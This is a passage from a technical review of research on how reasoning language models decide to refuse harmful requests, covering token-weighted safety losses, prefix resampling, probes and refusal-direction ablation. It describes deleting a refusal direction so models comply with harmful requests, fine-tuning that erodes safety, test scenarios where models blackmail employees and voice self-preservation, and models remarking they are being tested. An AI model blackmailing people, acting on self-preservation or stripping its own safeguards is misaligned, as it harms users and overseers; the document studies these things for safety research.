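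$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\phi(y^+)-\phi(y^-)\big), \qquad \phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training and $\beta$ is a constant. In pivotal token search, both "responses" are single tokens that follow the same prefix. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the good token's probability to the bad one's, and $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ the same ratio in the frozen copy. With $\beta = 1$ the loss becomes

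$$-\log\frac{\rho}{\rho+\rho_{\text{ref}}}$$

If the frozen copy gives the bad token twice the probability of the good one, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.22 once the model being trained gives the good token twice the probability of the bad one. When $\rho_{\text{ref}}=1$, the loss is identical to Reasoning-to-Defend's contrastive loss on its safety tags.

After a round of DPO on these pairs, the model's score rose from 77.1% to 80.5% on MATH and from 47.3% to 53.6% on GPQA. A round of ordinary DPO on full responses, with different data, gave 77.6% and 52.4%. Microsoft didn't run ordinary DPO on the same questions, so it's unclear how much the single-token pairs helped. About 1% of the pairs in the single-token round came from a mixture of safety data and questions the model couldn't answer, and the search for pivotal tokens covered only tasks with a known right answer. Microsoft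 also kept only questions that the model got right between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare outside that range. The same filter for refusal would discard every prompt that the model always refuses or always complies with.

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, use a cheaper test. They take solutions that the model itself wrote and got right, always choosing its most probable token. At each position they put in the second and then the third most probable token, and let the model finish each version. The original token counts as critical only if both versions end in a wrong answer. Replacing "calculate" with "determine" may leave the answer correct, for example, while replacing "consider" with "break" ruins it. With $c_t = 1$ for critical tokens and 0 for the rest, the loss is

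$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critical}} = -\frac{\sum_t c_t\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_t c_t}$$

Fewer than 12% of tokens usually qualify, so each carries more than eight times its ordinary weight, about as much as in SafeKey's control. But SafeKey kept the ordinary loss on all the other tokens, while this method removes it. The team fine-tuned five models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and averaged their accuracy over 11 mathematics benchmarks. For comparison, they also trained on the same number of tokens, choosing either those where the model was least certain or those that received the most attention.

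| Model | All tokens (SFT) | Least certain tokens | Most attended tokens | Critical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3% | 50.1% | 51.5% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 55.4% | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1% | 60.7% | 61.1% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.7% | 37.8% | 36.7% | 39.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 39.7% | 39.3% | 38.6% | 42.3% |

Training on the critical tokens beat the better of the two alternatives by 1.4 to 3.8 points on every model. SafeKey lacks this comparison, which keeps the amount of training text fixed and changes only which tokens are trained on. The gain over SFT is small on Llama-3.1-8B, where critical-token training did worse on GSM8K itself (55.6% against 57.2%). Ruan and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to not training on the other tokens, because training on every token makes a model's solutions less varied. Accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam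 questions, rose from 46.4% to 49.8%, so the method isn't limited to mathematics.

To find decisive tokens in a refusal, the test would need a judge in place of the answer check, and it would probably need to examine units larger than single tokens. A model that writes "this is harmful" could write "this is illegal" instead and still refuse. The test would then count each word as replaceable, even if the sentence as a whole determined the refusal.

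*STAIR* (2025) compares whole reasoning steps and applies this to safety. It grows a tree of possible continuations, gives each step a value, and pairs a better next step with a worse one that follows the same earlier reasoning. It keeps a pair only if the two values differ enough and the better step's value is also high. DPO on such a pair trains only the next step, since everything before it is identical. STAIR trains the model's own reasoning, though the model starts as a chat model and learns to reason during the training.

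### Finding safety tokens by comparing two models

When a company fine-tunes a safe chat model on its own data, the model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests, especially if the data contains a few harmful examples. To prevent this, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose PACT in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. The method tries to find the tokens that safe behaviour depends on and keep their probabilities from changing during fine-tuning.

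To find the tokens, the team had the aligned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to harmful prompts. At each position $t$ of its response, they compared the probability that it gave to each token $v$ with the probability from the base model, which has had no safety training:

$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[p_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t}) - p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

The "safety tokens" are the 50 vocabulary entries with the highest $d(v)$, not positions in a response. The top ten are "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant", which look like the wording of a polite refusal. Instruction training changes much more than safety, so some of these tokens may only reflect the aligned model's general style.

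The team then tested the list by adding 5 to the base model's score for each of the 50 tokens at every step, which multiplies their odds against any other token by about 148. Attack success fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting 50 random tokens left it at 35.0%. Blocking the safety tokens raised it only to 41.5%, compared with 34.0% for blocking random tokens. Wang and colleagues conclude that the aligned model depends strongly on these tokens, but they seem to have blocked them only in the base model, which wasn't very safe to begin with. Because they boosted the tokens at every step, the test also can't show when the model decides to refuse or comply.

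During later fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL term over the 50 tokens to the ordinary loss, with a weight of 3:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{3}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\sum_{v} r_t(v)\log\frac{r_t(v)}{f_t(v)}, \qquad r_t(v)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)\,d(v)}{\sum_u p_{\text{ref}}(u)\,d(u)}$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of response positions, $f_t$ is the fine-tuned model's distribution over the 50 tokens, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from the original aligned model. Multiplying by $d(v)$ trains the model to favour the most typical refusal words more than the original did. For example, if the aligned model gives two safety tokens equal probability and their $d$ values are 0.03 and 0.01, the target splits 75% to 25% between them.

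When a training example is harmful, the aligned model reads the partial harmful answer along with the request and may lean towards continuing it. PACT therefore mixes the aligned model's scores with those it gives when it reads only the partial answer, without the request. This no-prompt version gets a weight of $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ compares how widely the fine-tuned model and the no-prompt version spread their probability over the safety tokens. Since $\Delta$ always lies between $-1$ and $1$, the weight stays between 27% and 73%. The paper presents the mixing as a switch that turns on for harmful examples, but under its formula the no-prompt version also gets about half the weight on harmless ones, at least early in the response.

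The main experiments fine-tuned four chat models on 4,500 examples of an everyday task and 500 harmful examples. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attack success on HarmBench was 7.0% before this training. It rose to about 95% after ordinary SFT on each of three tasks, and to between 13.5% and 29.5% with PACT. Task accuracy was 0.8 to 3.1 points lower than with SFT. The team also added the parts of the method one at a time on a news classification task:

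| Training | StrongREJECT attack success | HarmBench attack success |
|---|---|---|
| KL term over the whole vocabulary | 36.7% | 73.0% |
| KL term over the 50 safety tokens only | 25.9% | 69.0% |
| With weights $d(v)$ | 18.9% | 51.5% |
| With the no-prompt version mixed in | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| With that mixing fading later in the response | 5.8% | 13.5% |

Choosing the tokens lowers the HarmBench rate by 4 points, and mixing in the no-prompt version lowers it by 41, so most of the protection on that test comes from giving the model a better target to copy. On StrongREJECT, the choice of tokens accounts for about a third of the gain. The team didn't try the mixed target with the whole vocabulary, which would have shown whether limiting it to 50 tokens is necessary. Safety stayed fairly stable with as many as 1,600 tokens.

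None of this involves reasoning traces. The PACT paper notes that a chat model writes its refusal phrase within the first five to ten tokens of a response, and PACT's adjustments are strongest there. A reasoning model uses those tokens to restate the request, so the method would need a new list of tokens and would have to apply its adjustments in a different place.

### Averaging the loss for each component

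The guardrail that Islam and colleagues trained in 2026 has the dilution problem in its plainest form, because its whole purpose is a one-word verdict. Given a prompt, it writes up to 24 tokens arguing that the prompt is safe, 24 arguing that it is unsafe, and 40 weighing the two. It then names the winner and fills in a short form with the label and the phrases that make the prompt unsafe. Their loss averages each kind of token separately and then adds up the averages:

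$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lambda_c\,\frac{1}{|M_c|}\sum_{i\in M_c}-\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

where $M_c$ is the set of tokens in component $c$. The weights $\lambda_c$ are 1 for the label and the phrases, 0.5 for the winner, and 0.1 for the reasoning and the fixed formatting. A further small term, left out here, pulls the hidden states of the deliberation towards those of the correct argument.

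Suppose that the output has 88 reasoning tokens, one token each for the winner and the label, 6 for the phrases and 12 for formatting, and that all tokens have the same loss. The shares of the total are then:

| Component | Tokens | Ordinary loss | Component averages, all weights 1 | Component averages, the team's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 88 | 81.5% | 20% | 3.7% |
| Winner | 1 | 0.9% | 20% | 18.5% |
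| Label | 1 | 0.9% | 20% | 37.0% |
| Phrases | 6 | 5.6% | 20% | 37.0% |
| Formatting | 12 | 11.1% | 20% | 3.7% |

Under the ordinary loss, doubling the length of the reasoning cuts the label's share of the total to 0.5%, but averaging each component separately keeps that share constant at any length. Separate averaging seems to matter much more than the weights. On a development set, the guardrail's F1 score for unsafe prompts was 88.1% with all weights at 1 and 87.9% with the weights the team chose, and every other setting they tried scored within a point of that.

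A guardrail trained on a dataset called AEGIS2.0 scored 83.9% on that dataset's test prompts when it gave its verdict without reasoning. When it learned to reason first, it scored 77.8% with the ordinary loss and 87.1% with component averages. Component averages scored higher than the ordinary loss in 34 of the 36 comparisons where both were used with the same style of reasoning.

The extra weight may have helped here because the guardrail's label comes from outside the trace. Reasoning-to-Defend's safety tags also come from outside the trace, while SafeKey's key sentence is part of it.

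Two annotators read the guardrail's output on 200 test prompts and found that the deliberation's conclusion matched the final label in about 85% of cases and the correct label in about 80%. On the full test set, the guardrail mislabelled about 14% of safe and 14% of unsafe prompts, so its labels were probably right somewhat more often than its deliberations. Heavy training on the verdict may thus improve the verdict without making the reasoning equally good. That may be acceptable for a reasoning model if only the refusal matters, but it weakens the idea that the model decides in its trace.

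### Weighting the trace and the answer by harmfulness

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, divide each response into just two parts, the trace and the answer. To test whether refusal depends on reasoning, they first switched off a tenth of the attention heads in the first 11 layers, choosing those from whose outputs a classifier could best separate right from wrong answers to commonsense questions. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on such questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, close to guessing, while its rate of safe responses to plain harmful prompts only fell from 100% to 99.6%. The paper concludes that refusal doesn't depend on reasoning. But the classifiers did little better than chance in those layers, so the choice of heads was partly arbitrary, and the paper reports no run with other heads switched off.

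They then trained four base models, three from the Llama family and one from Mistral, to write reasoning traces. The training set had 20,000 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o, and a fifth of the examples were about safety. In about 15% of the remaining failures, the trace and the answer disagreed, with sound reasoning before a harmful answer or bad reasoning before a safe one. Ordinary DPO scores each response as a whole, so it doesn't identify which part went wrong.

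For each jailbreak prompt in the next stage, the model wrote five responses. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of the trace, the answer and the whole response from 0 to 1, and the team paired responses whose overall scores differed by more than 0.5. Let $d_{\text{trace}}$ and $d_{\text{answer}}$ be the differences in score between the preferred and the rejected response. The weights and the loss are

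$$w_{\text{trace}}=\frac{d_{\text{trace}}}{d_{\text{trace}}+d_{\text{answer}}}, \qquad w_{\text{answer}}=\frac{d_{\text{answer}}}{d_{\text{trace}}+d_{\text{answer}}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}=w_{\text{trace}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{trace}}+w_{\text{answer}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{answer}}$$

If the traces differ by 0.6 and the answers by 0.2, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Only the ratio matters, so differences of 3 and 1 would give the same weights.

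Splitting the loss into separate terms for the trace and the answer may have a larger effect than the weights. The gradient of $-\log\sigma(m)$ shrinks as the margin $m$ between the two responses grows. Suppose the model already prefers the good trace by a margin of 4 and is undecided between the answers, a margin of 0. Ordinary DPO adds the margins, so every token gets a gradient proportional to $1-\sigma(4)=0.018$. With separate losses and the weights above, the answer tokens get $0.25\times(1-\sigma(0))=0.125$, about seven times as much, because the preference for the good trace no longer shrinks the gradient on the answer.

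The paper doesn't discuss what happens to the formula when the preferred response has the safer answer but a slightly worse trace. The two differences then have opposite signs. For example, differences of $0.1$ for the trace and $-0.6$ for the answer give weights of $-0.2$ and $1.2$. The negative weight makes the model favour the rejected response's trace, which is sensible because that trace is safer. But the weights grow without limit as the sum of the differences approaches zero, and a negative weight means maximising a DPO loss, which has no upper bound.

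The team measured attack success on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests disguised in 20 ways, such as slang, persuasion, ciphers and other languages. Attacks on the untrained models succeeded about 40% of the time on average.

| Model | SFT with traces | DPO without traces | Alignment-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.6% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
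| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

The middle column isn't a fair test of the weights because those models learned from different preference data and started from SFT without traces. Hu and colleagues compared the two losses on the same data only for Llama-3.1-8B, and they report that the weighted version was better on both safety and MMLU. They also report that ordinary DPO lowered Mistral-7B's MMLU score by about 7 points, to 41.45%. The results for Llama-2-7B have the same score and standard deviation, so one of the entries is probably a copying mistake.

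The precise weights may not matter much. When the team reused the pairs and weights from Llama-2-7B to train the other three models, attack success was 1.7% to 3.1%, higher than with each model's own pairs but still well below SFT. The team also reports that the models remained safe when text added to the prompt led them to skip their traces. As with Reasoning-to-Defend's shortened traces, the models kept much of their safety without the reasoning. Starting from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the method reached 2.9% attack success and 65.3% on MMLU, while STAIR reached 1.3% and 71.3% after three rounds of training, which took more compute.

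GPT-4o can tell that a trace is harmful, but its score doesn't show whether a different trace would have led to a different answer, so the weights reflect only correlation. *SAFER* (2025) builds pairs that come closer to isolating the trace's effect on the answer. For each prompt, it ranks a correct safety judgement first, a wrong judgement that the model then corrects second, and an uncorrected wrong judgement last. The last two start with the same wrong text. In DPO the probabilities of a shared opening cancel, so this pair trains only what the model writes from the point where it either corrects itself or carries on.

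*Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) trains large reasoning models to write a separate safety segment, then strengthens the habit with a round of DPO on 20,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. It ranks responses by whether the final answer is safe, whether the response contains a complete safety segment, and how thoroughly the trace and the segment deal with safety. A safe answer with the segment ranks above a safe answer without it. Some pairs can therefore contain two safe answers, and from those the model learns to write the segment whether or not it was the reason for the refusal.

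## Resampling traces sentence by sentence to find where refusal is settled

The studies that trained models to refuse mostly used benchmark scores to infer when a model decides whether to refuse. A more direct method is to stop a model partway through a trace, let it finish many times from there, and count how often it refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this with open models in work first released in July 2025 as *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) and later revised and renamed.

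Two of their four models are the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which Zhou and colleagues also used for SafeKey. The other two are Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. DeepSeek documents no safety training for the distilled models beyond what they learned by imitating R1. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall a written safety policy and reason about it in the trace.

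### Fixing the trace and sampling the answer

The first experiment tests whether the trace matters at all. The team took 1,946 prompts from five benchmarks of harmful and borderline requests, and added 500 more borderline ones because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the others. For each prompt, a model wrote five traces, and for each trace it wrote five answers. A judge model then read the prompt and the answer, without the trace, and gave a compliance score:

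$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refusal})\times\frac{\text{specificity}+\text{convincingness}}{2}$$

The refusal rating is either 0 or 1, and the other two ratings range from 0 to 1, so a refusal gets an overall score of 0 and a detailed, convincing answer gets 1. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, was also one of the four models tested.

For each prompt, the team compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores with the standard deviation of the five scores from a single trace, averaged over the five traces. If every answer after one trace scores 0 and every answer after another scores 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across the two traces but zero within each. If the trace had no influence, fixing it would leave the spread about the same.

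Comparing answers across traces can show whether the trace affects the answer, because the traces are random samples from the same prompt. The model writes its answer using only the prompt and the text of the trace, so if answers differ between traces by more than chance would explain, the text of the trace caused the difference. Similar answers across traces don't prove that the trace has no effect, since a model could decide during the trace and still reach the same decision every time.

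| Model | Mean score | Spread with the prompt fixed | Spread with prompt and trace fixed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B distilled | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| 8B distilled | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Some of this reduction is an artefact of averaging standard deviations over small groups. Suppose that the trace has no influence, and that one answer in 25 happens to score 1 while the rest score 0. The spread over all 25 is about 0.20. Four of the traces have a spread of zero and the fifth has about 0.40, so the average within traces is 0.08, a reduction of 60% with no cause behind it. On a prompt with evenly split outcomes, the same artefact produces a reduction of only about 12%. Variances would have avoided the problem, because they add up:

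$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(s\mid\text{trace})\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{trace}]\big)$$

The last term is the part the trace explains. The reductions for the first three models probably overstate the trace's influence somewhat, but GPT-OSS-20B's reduction is too large for the artefact to explain.

Individual prompts give clearer evidence. On the request about identity theft and stolen cards, the 8B distilled model wrote five traces, and the team sampled ten answers from each. The mean scores were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and all ten answers from each trace got the same score. If the trace didn't matter and each answer had a 40% chance of complying, all ten answers from a trace would agree less than 1% of the time. Here they agreed for all five traces.

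### Prefix resampling

The team used prefix resampling to find where in the trace the outcome is settled. They split a trace into sentences and had the model generate ten complete continuations from the prompt alone, ten from the prompt and the first sentence, ten from the prompt and the first two sentences, and so on to the end. Scoring the continuations gives an estimate of $q_t$, the probability of refusal, at each sentence boundary. The outcome is more or less settled where the ten scores stop varying.

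Ten continuations give only a rough estimate of the refusal rate. A prefix from which the model refuses 75% of the time produces ten refusals out of ten about 6% of the time, so ten are too few to check a strict threshold such as the 0.95 that Ri and colleagues use for a "locked" outcome.

The procedure comes from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, who used 100 continuations per sentence on mathematics problems. For an average trace of 144 sentences, that is about 14,400 continuations. They also added a step that Yamaguchi and colleagues left out. Suppose a model nearly always writes "I should check the policy" at a certain point. Resampling from just before that sentence mostly brings it back, and the outcomes before and after it look the same even if it is essential. Bogdan and colleagues therefore counted only continuations whose replacement sentence $T_i$ differs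 in meaning from the original sentence $S_i$, and compared the two distributions over final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when the sentence is kept, and $A'$ is the final answer when it is replaced. If a model refused 90% of the time after the original sentence and 50% after the replacements, the importance would be 0.51. In their mathematics traces, sentences that state a plan or express doubt mattered more than sentences that carry out a calculation.

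### Choosing the prompts, and the contrast between two models

Yamaguchi and colleagues applied prefix resampling only to prompts where the trace determines the outcome. They required a spread of at least 0.43 with the prompt fixed and at most 0.03 with the trace fixed. From the prompts that qualified, they randomly drew 32 for the 8B distilled model and 32 for GPT-OSS-20B.

Under these thresholds, with five complete traces and scores of 0 or 1, a prompt qualifies only if its traces split two to three and all the answers to each trace agree. Every qualifying prompt therefore has a large spread before the trace begins and almost none when it ends, so the experiment can only show where in between the spread drops. Bogdan and colleagues similarly kept problems that their model solved 25% to 75% of the time.

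Such prompts are uncommon for GPT-OSS-20B. At least 32 of the 2,446 (1.3%) qualified. The average spread was only 0.045, so at most about 10% can have had a spread of 0.43 or more. The test leaves out the many requests that this model always refuses or always answers.

On the selected prompts, the 8B distilled model's spread drops sharply early in the trace, often after a single sentence, and stays low. GPT-OSS-20B's spread falls gradually over the trace. The team suggests that distillation may be part of the reason, because a model that learns to imitate traces may reproduce the form of deliberation without its function. They also note that the two models differ in size, so the contrast can't be attributed to the training method alone.

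The prompts also differ. The published examples for the 8B model are plainly harmful requests, such as the one about identity theft, while those for GPT-OSS-20B are borderline, including a request for a post arguing that surrogacy should be illegal. A borderline request gives a model more to weigh, so a gradual decision may be due to the request as much as the model. Running both models on the same prompts would have separated these effects, though there might be few prompts on which both are undecided.

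### Changing the opening sentence

The early drop led the team to test opening sentences on their own. In this experiment, the identity-theft request led to compliance after one opening and refusal after another. The 8B model had written both openings itself, and both only restate the request, one as the model's own task and the other as a question from someone else.

The same difference appears in all six prompts for which the team published results. The 28 openings for these prompts fall into three groups by how they present the request. The table shows the average of the mean compliance scores in each group, for the 8B model that wrote the openings and for the 7B distilled model, which the team forced to start with the same sentences.

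| How the opening presents the request | Openings | 8B: average (range) | 7B: average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone, or "the user", is asking for it | 9 | 0.01 (0.00–0.07) | 0.05 (0.00–0.15) |
| It mentions a query, a user or a person to help, but nobody is asking | 6 | 0.17 (0.00–0.39) | 0.37 (0.00–0.64) |
| The task is simply the model's own | 13 | 0.80 (0.32–0.99) | 0.90 (0.51–1.00) |

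When the opening attributes the request to someone else, the models almost always refuse, even if it expresses no concern. An opening that called the identity-theft question "really concerning" scored 0.07, no lower than the neutral one. When the model takes on the task as its own, it usually complies. Smaller changes in wording also matter. On a request about stealing personal information, "how to steal" scored 0.48 and "how someone might steal" scored 0.86, perhaps because the second sounds like curiosity about a crime, though with 15 runs each, some of the gap may be chance.

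The pattern largely carries over to the 7B model, whose scores were higher for 20 of the 28 openings, lower for three and the same for five. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited the association from DeepSeek-R1, but they didn't test R1 or try the 7B model's openings on the 8B model. A simpler possibility is that any model trained on enough English text tends to refuse after "someone is asking me". Forcing the same openings on Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-20B would help distinguish these explanations.

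### What an early decision means for the key sentence

Nearly all of these openings restate the query. SafeKey defines the key sentence as coming after the restatement, so on these prompts the outcome is often settled before the key sentence begins.

If the model refuses only 2% of the time after a certain restatement of the request, a key sentence that always leads to refusal can appear in at most 2% of the model's own continuations from that point. SafeKey's observation that key sentences expressing worry correlate with refusal can still be true, because a restatement that presents the request as someone else's makes both more likely.

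A loss on the key sentence could still help. Prefix resampling measures the effect of the sentences that a model writes now, and training could make it express concern after a restatement that ordinarily leads to compliance. If that new sentence led the model to refuse, the loss would work even though the key sentence had little effect on the outcome before training. SafeKey's control, which put extra loss on the key sentence and gained nothing, is evidence against this in practice. The success of SafeKey's two heads fits an early decision better, because they act on the hidden states of the prompt and the restatement, and the model uses the last of the prompt's states to choose the first word of its trace.

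One could also train the opening directly, for example with DPO on pairs of openings that lead to opposite outcomes, but this risks over-refusal. All the published openings come from harmful or doubtful requests, so it isn't clear whether "the user is asking me" also makes these models more likely to refuse a harmless question. The experiments used plain requests, not jailbreaks, while most of SafeKey's gains came on jailbreaks. A model might need several sentences to restate a long role-play prompt, and the outcome might stay undecided for longer.

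### Removing a refusal direction

PreSafe trains the hidden states at the prompt instead of training on text. A result from Yamaguchi and colleagues also bears on this approach. Arditi and others had earlier found that in chat models without reasoning, a single direction in the hidden states carries refusal, and that deleting it makes the models comply with harmful requests with little other damage.

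The team repeated this with their four reasoning models. They averaged the hidden states for prompts that a model refused at least 80% of the time, did the same for prompts that it answered at least 80% of the time, and took the difference as the refusal direction $\hat r$, scaled to length 1. During generation, they removed that direction from every hidden state $x$:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^\top x$$

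One version of the refusal direction came from the last tokens of the prompt and another from the tokens of the trace. Both were built from single traces whose five answers all agreed. Harmful compliance rose in all four models, but less reliably than in chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. Refusal in these models therefore seems to depend on more than one direction, or on one that ordinary reasoning also uses.

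The experiment can't locate the decision, because it deletes the direction at every token. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B normally cites its policy and refuses a request about illegal drug production. With the direction deleted, its trace suggests that the user might be a scientist, and the model then answers. The deletion could have taken effect at the prompt, in the trace or at both.

### Sentences the model would not have written

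Inserting a sentence into a model's trace is a fair test only if the model might have written that sentence itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. They used scenarios in which a model working as a company's assistant can blackmail an employee or threaten to expose private information. To discourage this, they inserted sentences into the trace that expressed doubt or ethical concern, or suggested other options.

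Off-policy sentences, meaning those written by hand, taken from other models or taken from the same model in another context, had almost no effect on the outcome. Resampling at the chosen point and keeping a sentence with the intended meaning had much larger effects, and for some targets it stopped the blackmail completely. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the off-policy sentences had no visible effect even on the text around them, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones.

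Yamaguchi and colleagues' openings are on-policy for the 8B model, which wrote them for the same prompts. The 7B model did not write them, but they had large effects there too. Using another model's openings did no harm, possibly because an opening has no earlier reasoning to contradict.

A key sentence can clash with the text before it, so writing "This is concerning" by hand into a trace that began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" could understate the sentence's effect. A better test of SafeKey's claim would draw many key sentences from the model after the same restatement, sort them into worried and planning ones, and let the model continue from each. The number of draws needed depends on how open the outcome still is. If only 2% of the model's key sentences are worried, collecting 30 of them takes about 1,500 draws.

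### Keeping or cutting a sentence, and selection effects

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran into a further problem when they tried to remove a sentence. They studied remarks in which a model suspects it is being tested. Some concern capabilities ("testing if I can follow instructions") and others safety ("testing my boundaries"). On 55 harmful prompts, Qwen3-32B refused in 42.6% of responses with only capabilities remarks and 79.8% of those with only safety remarks.

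To test whether the remarks cause the difference, they took traces that contained one and sampled ten continuations from just before the remark and ten from just after it. About two thirds of the continuations from before the remark included one of the same kind, and more than half of those had it in the next sentence.

Over all the continuations, the study's counts give a refusal rate of 45.5% when a capabilities remark was kept and 45.7% when it was cut. For safety remarks, the rates were 74.6% and 73.5%. Traces with safety remarks ended in refusal 29 points more often than traces with capabilities remarks, but keeping the remark itself changed the rate by about one point at most. Most of the difference was already present in the prompt and the earlier part of the trace. Zhuang and Aranguri report that an earlier study of another model, Kimi K2.5, found that the sentence itself drove the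 change, so models differ on this too.

Keeping only the cut continuations in which the remark never returns does not clearly fix the comparison. For capabilities remarks, these refused 32.9% of the time, against 44.9% for continuations with the remark kept and no further one. The raw difference is 12 points, but the study's own estimate of the gap is only 0.8 points, presumably because it compares within prompts. Its estimate for safety remarks is 3.9 points. Zhuang and Aranguri decline to interpret either estimate as causal.

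Their reason is a selection effect. Suppose that a remark about a test has no influence, and that the model's continuations from some point in a trace fall into two equal groups. In one group it is cautious, always mentions a test and refuses 80% of the time. In the other it never mentions a test and refuses 30% of the time. The model refuses 55% of the time whether the remark is kept or cut. But if the researcher cuts the remark and discards every continuation that mentions a test, only the 30% group remains, and the remark seems to raise the refusal rate by 25 points. A researcher who deleted a key sentence expressing concern and kept only the traces that never expressed concern again would introduce the same bias, since those are mostly the traces in which the model was inclined to help.

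Inserted remarks had a larger effect. Zhuang and Aranguri took one trace without any such remark for each of 52 prompts, replaced a sentence at a random point with a remark about being tested, and sampled 50 continuations. The model refused 48.8% of the time after a remark that this might be a test of its ability to follow complex instructions, and 70.7% after a remark that it might be a test of its ability to refuse. That is a difference of 22 points, whereas the model's own remarks of this kind barely change the outcome. A key sentence could likewise steer a trace when a researcher inserts it but mostly follow from the earlier text when the model writes it unprompted.

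Macar and colleagues partly address the problem that an idea removed from a trace can reappear later. Each time the idea comes back, they resample that sentence too, and they count how many replacements it takes before the idea stays away. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four replacements, and removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near even odds, that is a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more influence.

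Replacing sentences as they appear distorts the sample less than discarding whole traces. Some selection may remain, because the final measure uses only the traces in which the idea no longer appears. To apply this to refusal, researchers would replace every expression of concern as the model writes it and then count how often the model still refuses.

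## Reading the refusal decision from the model before it writes a word

Prefix resampling is slow because it needs many continuations from every point in a trace. In June 2026, Ri and colleagues tried to predict the outcome from the model's hidden states at the start of the trace, then tested how much the rest of the trace could still change it. They conclude that current reasoning models do little real deliberation about safety, and that the trace mostly follows a direction set near its beginning.

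### A probe on the first token of the trace

The team used four open models: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning. The harmful prompts were 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and 500 from FORTRESS, a set of expert-written prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime. Another 6,750 prompts were harmless but likely to look suspicious. Each model responded once to each prompt. The team counted a final answer as a refusal if at least three of four guardrail models labelled it as one.

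The probe is a logistic regression, like the one Yin and colleagues used. Its input is the last-layer hidden state at the first token of the trace, reduced to the 100 directions along which the states vary most. The team used five-fold cross-validation, so each prompt's predicted outcome came from a probe that hadn't trained on it.

They report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliance, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three refusals score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two compliances score 0.5 and 0.2, the probe ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83.

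AUROC measures only the ranking. To get yes-or-no predictions, the team also chose a cut-off and computed balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on refusals and accuracy on compliances. Plain accuracy would mislead here because Qwen3-8B complies with about 87% of the harmful prompts. A probe that always predicted compliance would therefore have a plain accuracy of about 87% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

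Within the harmful prompts and within the harmless ones, the AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, and balanced accuracy was between 76% and 88%. So the outcome is fairly predictable after the model has written one token.

That token could itself predict the outcome if traces that end in refusal tended to open with a different word, so the team fitted a probe that received only the token's identity. On all prompts together, this probe had an AUROC of 0.50 for Qwen3-8B and Olmo, 0.52 for Phi-4-Reasoning and 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B, while probes on the hidden states scored 0.90 to 0.97. Reasoning models often open the same way whether they go on to refuse or comply. Yang and colleagues found that in models of the DeepSeek-R1 type, the last layers favour words such as "Okay" for the first token and suppress words such as "Sorry", even when the model goes on to refuse.

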